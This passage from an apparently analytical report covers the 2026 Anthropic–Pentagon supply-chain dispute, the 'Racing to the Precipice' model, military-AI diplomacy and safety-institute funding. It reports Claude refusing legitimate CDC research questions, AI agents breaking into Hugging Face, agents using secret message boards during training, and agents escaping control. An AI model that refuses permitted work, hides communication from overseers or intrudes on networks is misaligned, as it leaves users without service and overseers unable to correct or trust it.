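The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in September under the broader law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. For the majority, it did not matter whether Anthropic meant any harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could by itself constrain military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because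 she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate work, but it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

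Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading of the law "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, contractors must keep Claude out of Pentagon work if contracting officers tell them to, but the ban on all other business with Anthropic has no legal force.

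### Whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude

Claude was hard to remove. A source told Reuters that Palantir had built parts of its Maven Smart System around Claude and would have to rebuild them for another model (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Hegseth's six months ran out at the end of August. On September 11, the Pentagon was still planning to move its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

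On October 5 the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before to help with intelligence and with operations against Iran, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić*, a Polish summary of the BBC's reporting. Later in October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar had a commercial interest in describing the change as smooth.

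Michael was less categorical on November 20, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," he replied, in an interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and repairing security flaws, as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. By the Pentagon's account, Claude is no longer used in its combat work, but some offices may still use an Anthropic model.

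### Who should set the limits

The democratic case for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president who misuses force but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A commander under missile attack should not have to call a supplier to ask for an exception. The America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses after the military has come to depend on its product, as the Pentagon depended on Claude in Maven (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

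This argument is weaker where the law is unclear or out of date. Government lawyers often decide in secret what the law allows, and Congress wrote much of the law on surveillance before software could read millions of messages. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in either disputed use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's prohibitions would have barely restricted the Pentagon. Officials could still fear that other suppliers would impose their own prohibitions.

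Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He based his proposals on what Anthropic knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A company can refuse to certify its product for a use it was not built for, and a customer who disagrees can buy from another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

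The comparison has limits. Only a few companies make frontier models, so if all of them refused the same use, they would effectively veto it. That has not happened, since OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed agreements with the Pentagon during the dispute. The ladder comparison also doesn't cover surveillance, where Anthropic objected to some things that Claude might do very well.

A government that insists on unrestricted use and a developer that insists on restrictions are less at odds than the dispute suggests, because the government can buy elsewhere and the developer can accept losing the contract. The designation went further by making it risky for other companies to work with the developer.

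In July 2026 OpenAI published principles that put more weight on government, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company warned that AI can concentrate state power and reduce human judgment in important decisions, but argued that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. OpenAI said its role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", as quoted in NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes national security partnership principles for government AI use*.

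OpenAI sounds closer to Hegseth than to Amodei on who may limit military use. But it also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon too. Until Congress passes such a law, the Pentagon and its suppliers have to settle by contract how to handle uses that existing law does not address.

### How far this was about misalignment

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This objection covers both malfunction and misalignment, since either can make a weapon strike the wrong target. Anthropic also told the court that a model's responses can diverge from its trainers' goals, and this is close to the definition of misalignment. It said the risk is greater when the model acts with little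 supervision.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about civil liberties. The company argued that lawmakers had not written current surveillance laws with AI's capabilities in mind. An agency could, for example, buy location records and have a model build a profile of everyone who attended a protest. A model that did this perfectly would make the problem worse. But Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which could be a malfunction or misalignment.

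The dispute was partly about misalignment, but loss of control, the danger that safety researchers fear most, hardly came up. In the statements that the court quotes, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", in which people use AI to control other people, and did not argue that Claude might escape human control. The case against autonomous weapons would weaken if models became more reliable, but the case against mass surveillance would grow stronger as they became more capable.

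The Pentagon also worried that a model might not do what its users want. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Unpredictability is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because the models that replaced Claude are also black boxes. Hegseth had also told officials in January to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that a supplier who accepts every lawful use has less reason to train its model to refuse. But the outcome may make other companies less candid about what their models do wrong. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that in November a Trump-aligned think tank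 supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models. If courts accept such warnings as evidence against a supplier, other companies will have a reason to disclose less.

### What each kind of limit can prevent

A supplier can limit military use in several ways, and the dispute involved all of them.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
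| Usage policy | Forbidden uses by customers who follow the rules | Secret breaches, and any use that the contract allows anyway |
| Contract term | The same, with legal grounds to end the deal after a breach | Breaches that the supplier never learns about |
| Behavior trained into the model | Requests that the model recognizes as forbidden | Harmful work that looks ordinary |
| Monitoring run by the supplier | Forbidden use that the monitoring software detects | Use that the software misses or that takes place outside the supplier's systems |

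A supplier writes a usage policy for many customers, while a contract term is agreed with one customer. An "any lawful use" clause overrides the supplier's policy without changing the model. No technical controls enforced Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests or the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded for each one. If officers had used Claude to spy on Americans, Anthropic might have found out only from the press.

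A model's trained behavior applies to every request, even on a network that the supplier cannot see. But the model can judge a request only from the information in that conversation. For example, an analyst might ask it to match two lists of phone numbers, then ask in a separate conversation for a map of where some of the phones have been. Neither request alone looks like mass surveillance. The model may also refuse legitimate work, as it did at the CDC. To correct either fault in a model that the Pentagon already has, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests.

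OpenAI relies more on monitoring. It says it runs its models in the cloud, where its own classifiers (software that checks for forbidden use) can operate, and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved. It also says it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. Outsiders cannot check how well the safeguards work on classified networks.

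Running models only in the cloud makes it hard to put one in a drone that has to fly through jamming, but a headquarters can still ask a cloud model to choose targets and then approve whatever it suggests. The arrangement also gives OpenAI more technical influence over daily use than Anthropic ever had, because OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon accepted this even though it had blacklisted Anthropic partly out of fear that the company might interfere with Claude during operations.

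A contract that keeps a model away from weapons does not depend on the model's goals, provided that the customer obeys it. This gives contractual limits, which looked weakest in this dispute, one advantage against misalignment. If a model is misaligned, its training has failed, so a rule it learned in that training may fail too.

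## How arms-race pressure affects misalignment risk

A limit that the Pentagon and its supplier agree on does not bind any other army. Officials who expect rivals to ignore such limits have a reason to reject them, and safety researchers fear that AI developers will reject precautions for the same reason. The drone war is an example of the security dilemma. When Ukraine gives its drones software that defeats jamming, Russian troops are less safe, so Russia fields more autonomous drones and Ukraine then needs better interceptors.

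Arms-race pressure gives armies a reason to field software sooner and test it less. It is less obvious that this pressure makes frontier models more likely to be misaligned.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known formal account of the danger. It models *n* teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as hoped with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

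A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/2 on average. Each team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which for *n* teams happens at

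*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams and full enmity, *s* = 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With enmity of 0.5, *s* = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 2) = 1, and both teams take every precaution. Five teams with full enmity would choose *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent.

The paper has separate formulas for teams that know more. For two teams and µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

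| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In the model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, but knowledge of capabilities, surprisingly, raises it. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to move faster, while a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Good intelligence about a rival's laboratories could therefore make a close race more dangerous. However, secrecy is a poor remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, it can also hinder trust-building.

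### Where the model may fail

The model assumes that the first team to finish wins permanently. But companies release new AI models every few months, and the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk quickly. A team that expects to lose its lead within a year has less reason to risk a disaster to get ahead.

It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Some do, such as a month of extra testing, but training agents to stay within their instructions also makes them a better product, so some safety work may help a team win.

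Real developers cannot calculate *s* either. In the example with full enmity, both teams knowingly accept an even chance of disaster. Governments that knew the risk was that high would probably look for a way out, but the basic model has none, because the teams choose only once and there is no regulator. But a developer who underestimates the danger may take more risk than the model predicts. The model also leaves out smaller accidents that might frighten everyone into being more careful, as the Hugging Face breach may yet do.

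The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts, but the directions of the effects are more believable, because it takes few assumptions to explain why hostile competitors in a close race would take more risks.

### Which race Russia and Iran are in

Russia and Iran are not teams in this race. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States led in AI and China was second, and suggested that nobody else was close. He added, "But whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". This is almost exactly the model's assumption about finishing first.

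Military adoption, which means putting AI into weapons and headquarters, is different from frontier development, which means training ever more capable general-purpose models. To counter Russian drones, Ukraine mostly needs to adopt small, specialized models. Neither a Ukrainian company that trains an interceptor to recognize Shahed drones nor a Gulf state that buys the interceptor brings anyone closer to an AI system that could escape human control. The company could even use year-old software with a better camera.

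Cyber defense is harder to separate from the frontier race. If Russian or Iranian hackers can download a capable model, defenders may need a better one to find the flaws first. Frudd reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument about China, telling CNBC that attacks using AI come from "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defense is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Bessent overstates his case, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models. But his argument would also apply to Russian and Iranian hackers, wherever their models come from.

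### What could still connect them

Spending on defense against Russia and Iran could help fund the frontier AI race even if neither country is in it, but the amounts are small. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the agreement would have supplied about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue, or 1.5 percent if actual revenue was a tenth of the reported figure. The $2.3 billion that the Pentagon wants in 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network equals about 3.5 percent of Anthropic's reported annualized revenue.

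The agreement mattered more in 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller, and having military customers may reassure other buyers. But Anthropic reached $65 billion while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. A company that needed military money to train its next model could hardly have risked that fight.

Political cover for avoiding AI regulation is a stronger link, though it depends mostly on China. Abiri's main American example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but Congress did not enact. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote to the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Since Abiri set out to study the United States and China, his examples may understate how often lobbyists mention other countries. Still, this argument requires a rival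 that could overtake the United States, and neither Russia nor Iran could do so in frontier AI.

A military headquarters that adopts a frontier model to plan operations against Iran would also adopt any faults the model picked up in training. Misalignment could do much more harm there than in an office, even though the military wouldn't have caused it.

The competitors also need the same advanced chips. On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to them, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the race model, such controls let the leader be more careful by lengthening its lead, but they may also increase enmity, which would make the leader less careful. If a lead of 0.4 grew to 0.5 while enmity rose from 0.8 to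 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5.

Russia and Iran probably affect the frontier race most by getting Western governments into the habit of rushing. These governments concluded from the war in Ukraine that they should field new technology first, which makes sense for drones that the enemy learns to jam within weeks. Hegseth applied the same urgency to frontier models with his 30-day deadline. Suppliers who want his contracts have a reason to prepare releases faster and to treat objections from their own testers as delays. Nobody has measured how much this matters. Companies were already competing to reach paying customers first, so military deadlines may have little extra effect on their training.

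### Votes that cut across the battle lines

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape the race by agreement. The United States and Russia have been voting together on military AI at the United Nations, which suggests that hostility is not what stops governments from agreeing.

On November 6, 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It asked states to address the risks and set up a three-day meeting for 2026. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing this one. American diplomats objected that it might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, not that Russia would cheat. The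 committee approved a second resolution, on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed that one too, although it called only for joint study of the dangers and for humans to keep control of nuclear weapons.

In February 2026 the United States, Russia, China and Israel declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Fear of an enemy had some influence. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* explains that governments want responsible limits but worry that a less conscientious enemy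 could exploit them. Participants at a later UN meeting in Geneva discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge, but reached no consensus, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported.

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states can adopt a measure only if all of them agree. The treaty's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, with a report from government experts that set out "elements for an instrument". According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners wanted states to spend one year negotiating a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons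 and regulate the rest.

On the opening day of the UN talks, the Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) predicted that the United States and Russia would resist binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text got weaker during the last night. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports of the outcome agree with his. The Los Angeles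 Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the new deadline as 2028 and confirms that no country committed to binding rules.

Positions in Geneva cut across wartime alliances. Ukraine, China and Iran all supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of *The Guardian*'s reporting, while Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. Governments that expect to do well with autonomous weapons seem to want to avoid binding limits, whoever their enemies are. China and Iran may have found it easy to sound willing because they could count on Russia to refuse.

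Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with cluster munitions in 2008, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Even a strong treaty would do little to prevent misalignment in frontier models, since it would cover weapons that select their own targets, not how companies train general-purpose AI. It could still be useful by keeping a misaligned model away from some weapons.

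### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks between the United States and China are more relevant to the frontier AI race. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

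Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An incident channel could help with misalignment directly. If an American company lost control of an agent and it broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack unless someone in Washington could quickly explain what had happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that both would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. The channel also connects only two countries, so it would not help if the agent broke into a network in Russia or Iran,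 whose officials would probably be the most suspicious of an American explanation.

On November 20, Bessent announced a further agreement from Shenzhen, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua was more general, saying Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent did not define "major". The agreement as he described it would change little about Maven, where a person already approves every strike. Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30.

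The agreement shows that rivals can discuss limits during a race. But Bessent insisted that competition would continue regardless, and at the summit Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump later told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation if it did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

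### The call to slow down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated September 12, 2026. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and finally countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

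Each step requires more cooperation from adversaries than the last. A company can admit evaluators without China's agreement. American companies could also coordinate among themselves, although China would catch up if they slowed for long. The third step requires China's cooperation but hardly requires Russia's or Iran's, because neither country has a leading frontier project to slow.

Opponents reply that rivals would carry on, so a country that slows down alone would only give them the lead. The race model partly supports this. If the most careful team falls behind, the winner is a team that took fewer precautions. But in the version where all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be more careful and still win, as long as the extra caution slows it by less than its lead. The size of the American lead therefore matters a great deal. Trump says the United States leads "by a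 lot", and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If they are right, American companies can delay somewhat without losing the lead. McGuire, who thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, has more reason to worry about a delay.

Slowing frontier AI development would not stop militaries from using the models they already have. Ukraine could keep training its interceptors, and the Pentagon could use the time to test what it had bought. Russia might gain indirectly, because its developers adapt models that others publish. If Chinese companies did not slow down, they could publish better models for Russia to adapt, which is a reason to include China in any long pause.

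### How anyone would check

An agreement to slow down is worth little if each side suspects the other of cheating. Nuclear inspectors could check for cheating by taking physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. A drone that needs a person's approval and one that doesn't may also look the same, but they differ in their software, which a soldier could change after the inspectors leave.

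Frontier training should be easier to monitor than drone software, because it requires very large data centers. Satellites can find the buildings, and inspectors could count chips or measure electricity use. Inspectors would still have trouble telling whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Checking whether a finished model is safe is harder still. Researchers are trying to work out what a model has learned by studying its internal numbers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

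They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which make each side's activities more visible without limiting them. Shared testing methods and the incident channel would both qualify. They also discuss a harsher idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. This would require no inspectors, but a government that misjudged a rival's progress could start a conflict over a project that posed no threat.

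Reliable verification would not guarantee an agreement. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 despite decades of experience with nuclear verification. The evaluators Amodei wants inside frontier AI companies could in principle also report to foreign governments. But the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to welcome people who would see how close their best laboratories are to the next advance, and in the race model that knowledge can make the leader less careful.

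## What governments spend and do about misalignment

Even without an agreement with a rival, governments can pay for misalignment research at home, test models before release and prepare for more capable ones. The United States and Britain do all of this, but they plan to spend far more on drones and AI for their armed forces.

### The two budgets side by side

Fiscal 2026, which ended in September, is the fairest year to compare for the United States. The Pentagon's request for that year was the first to include a separate $13.4 billion line for autonomy and AI, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. Most of the named items are uncrewed vehicles for air, land and sea. Only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation.

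The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal office that tests frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better funded than CAISI. An AP story in Spanish, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, says CAISI's $10 million from Congress is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies just under $90 million. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, these figures put AISI's annual budget between £60 million and £70 million.

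| Spending | Amount | Period and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military autonomy and AI | $13.4 billion | Fiscal 2026, requested | MeriTalk |
| CAISI | About $15 million | Fiscal 2026, available | Transformer |
| UK military autonomous systems | Over £5 billion (£1.25 billion a year) | Four years, planned | Defence Investment Plan |
| UK military programs devoted to AI itself | £300 million (£75 million a year) | Four years, planned | Defence Investment Plan |
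| AISI | £60–70 million a year | 2026, estimated | América TeVé, Transformer |

On this basis, the American military request was about 900 times CAISI's funding, and British spending on autonomous systems is about 19 times AISI's. The ratios are smaller without the drones. The Pentagon's $200 million for AI and automation was 13 times CAISI's funding, and Britain's four military AI programs cost about as much per year as AISI. But these smaller ratios also exclude the AI inside the drones, so the true ratios are somewhere in between.

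Only part of each institute's budget goes to misalignment, because both also study misuse, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. Universities may also receive public grants for alignment research that these figures don't include. AISI's Alignment Project is one of the few funds meant only for alignment. It supports outside researchers and started in July 2025 with £15 million, some of it from companies and charities.

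The American gap would grow much larger under the Pentagon's plans for fiscal 2027. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) includes $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect commanders with weapons, and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that nearly $55 billion would go to the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but this appears to be largely the same money as the $54 billion, so the two figures should not be added.

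Most of the AI request, $46 billion, is for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in secure data centers. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) says the arsenal would include a "strategic training core" and smaller computing centers near military commands. This is the only military item large enough to affect the frontier AI race directly, since it equals about 70 percent of Anthropic's reported annualized revenue. But the money would be spread over several years, and the Pentagon may not get it.

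The arsenal depends on a separate $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By early December the package appeared unable to pass, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Without the package, the AI request falls to at most $12.5 billion and the request for autonomous systems to $14.8 billion. Senate Republicans have moved some of the package into the regular defense bill, including $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

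### Whether the money competes

Congress sets the military's budget and CAISI's mostly separately. It divides annual spending among twelve bills, and CAISI's parent agency gets its money from the commerce, justice and science bill rather than the defense bill. If Congress canceled a drone program, the savings would not automatically go to CAISI.

CAISI's budget competes with the military's when congressional leaders negotiate totals for defense and for everything else, but it is too small to affect military spending much. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, thinks it will need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about 0.15 percent of the $67 billion the Pentagon has requested for operations against Iran alone (Legal 500's *The 2026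 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)).

Budget procedure has been a bigger obstacle to spending on misalignment than the cost of drones. House appropriators set a ceiling of $20 million for CAISI, and Obernolte withdrew his amendment to raise it. A stopgap law also keeps spending across the government near 2026 levels until December 11, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

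Government AI offices compete more directly for staff. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to hire people who can test models because private companies pay them much more. Every AI office in the government has this problem, including the Pentagon's. A larger budget would help CAISI recruit, but if it hired its new testers from the Pentagon's short-staffed responsible-AI team, the government as a whole would be no better prepared.

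### The institutes in London and Washington

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said its work would not change, which was only partly accurate. Ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

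AISI kept working on misalignment after its name changed. The Alignment Project began five months later, and AISI still studies whether developers can keep control of models that may be misaligned. "Security" in the new name covers both Russian hackers and AI agents that evade their overseers, so a minister worried about either has a reason to fund the institute. But officials under pressure from an immediate threat could move staff from alignment to cyber defense without changing the institute's stated purpose.

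AISI cannot order a company to delay a model. Its influence comes from technical skill and access to officials. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reports that AISI feeds its findings into regulation and works with Britain's cyber defense agency. Transformer's main funder also pays for AI safety work, so the site may favor stronger institutes, but its comparison of AISI with CAISI rests largely on facts that others can check.

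CAISI, which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, also has no legal power over developers. It employs respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. But in April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, so outsiders can no longer check its findings.

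The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center attention and money. Both could happen, but if the center could not publish, Congress and the public would still depend on the White House's account, even if the center had more funding.

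### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

The defense authorization act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet at least every three months. Its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and several under secretaries.

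The committee's main task is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AGI. It must also forecast how such AI could develop and what adversaries might do with it. The law doesn't mention misalignment, but it requires the committee to study how commanders can keep oversight and whether people can override an AI system, both of which would matter if a model were misaligned.

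The committee's senior members have the authority to change how the Pentagon buys AI, but they have little time. The law reserves no seat for an outside AI scientist. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline or what the committee has done since. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and everything except a classified annex must be public. The committee's legal basis expires at the end of 2027, before many developers expect AGI. In June, a proposed House amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have created a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon.

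### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of CAISI a new argument. Obernolte cited the attack in the week OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, and OpenAI later asked for more support for the center. But more than four months after that disclosure, Congress has not passed the increase.

On September 29 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could find misalignment incidents that a company had missed or kept quiet about, such as agents using secret message boards during training. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, so a company could ignore an auditor's warning without breaking any law.

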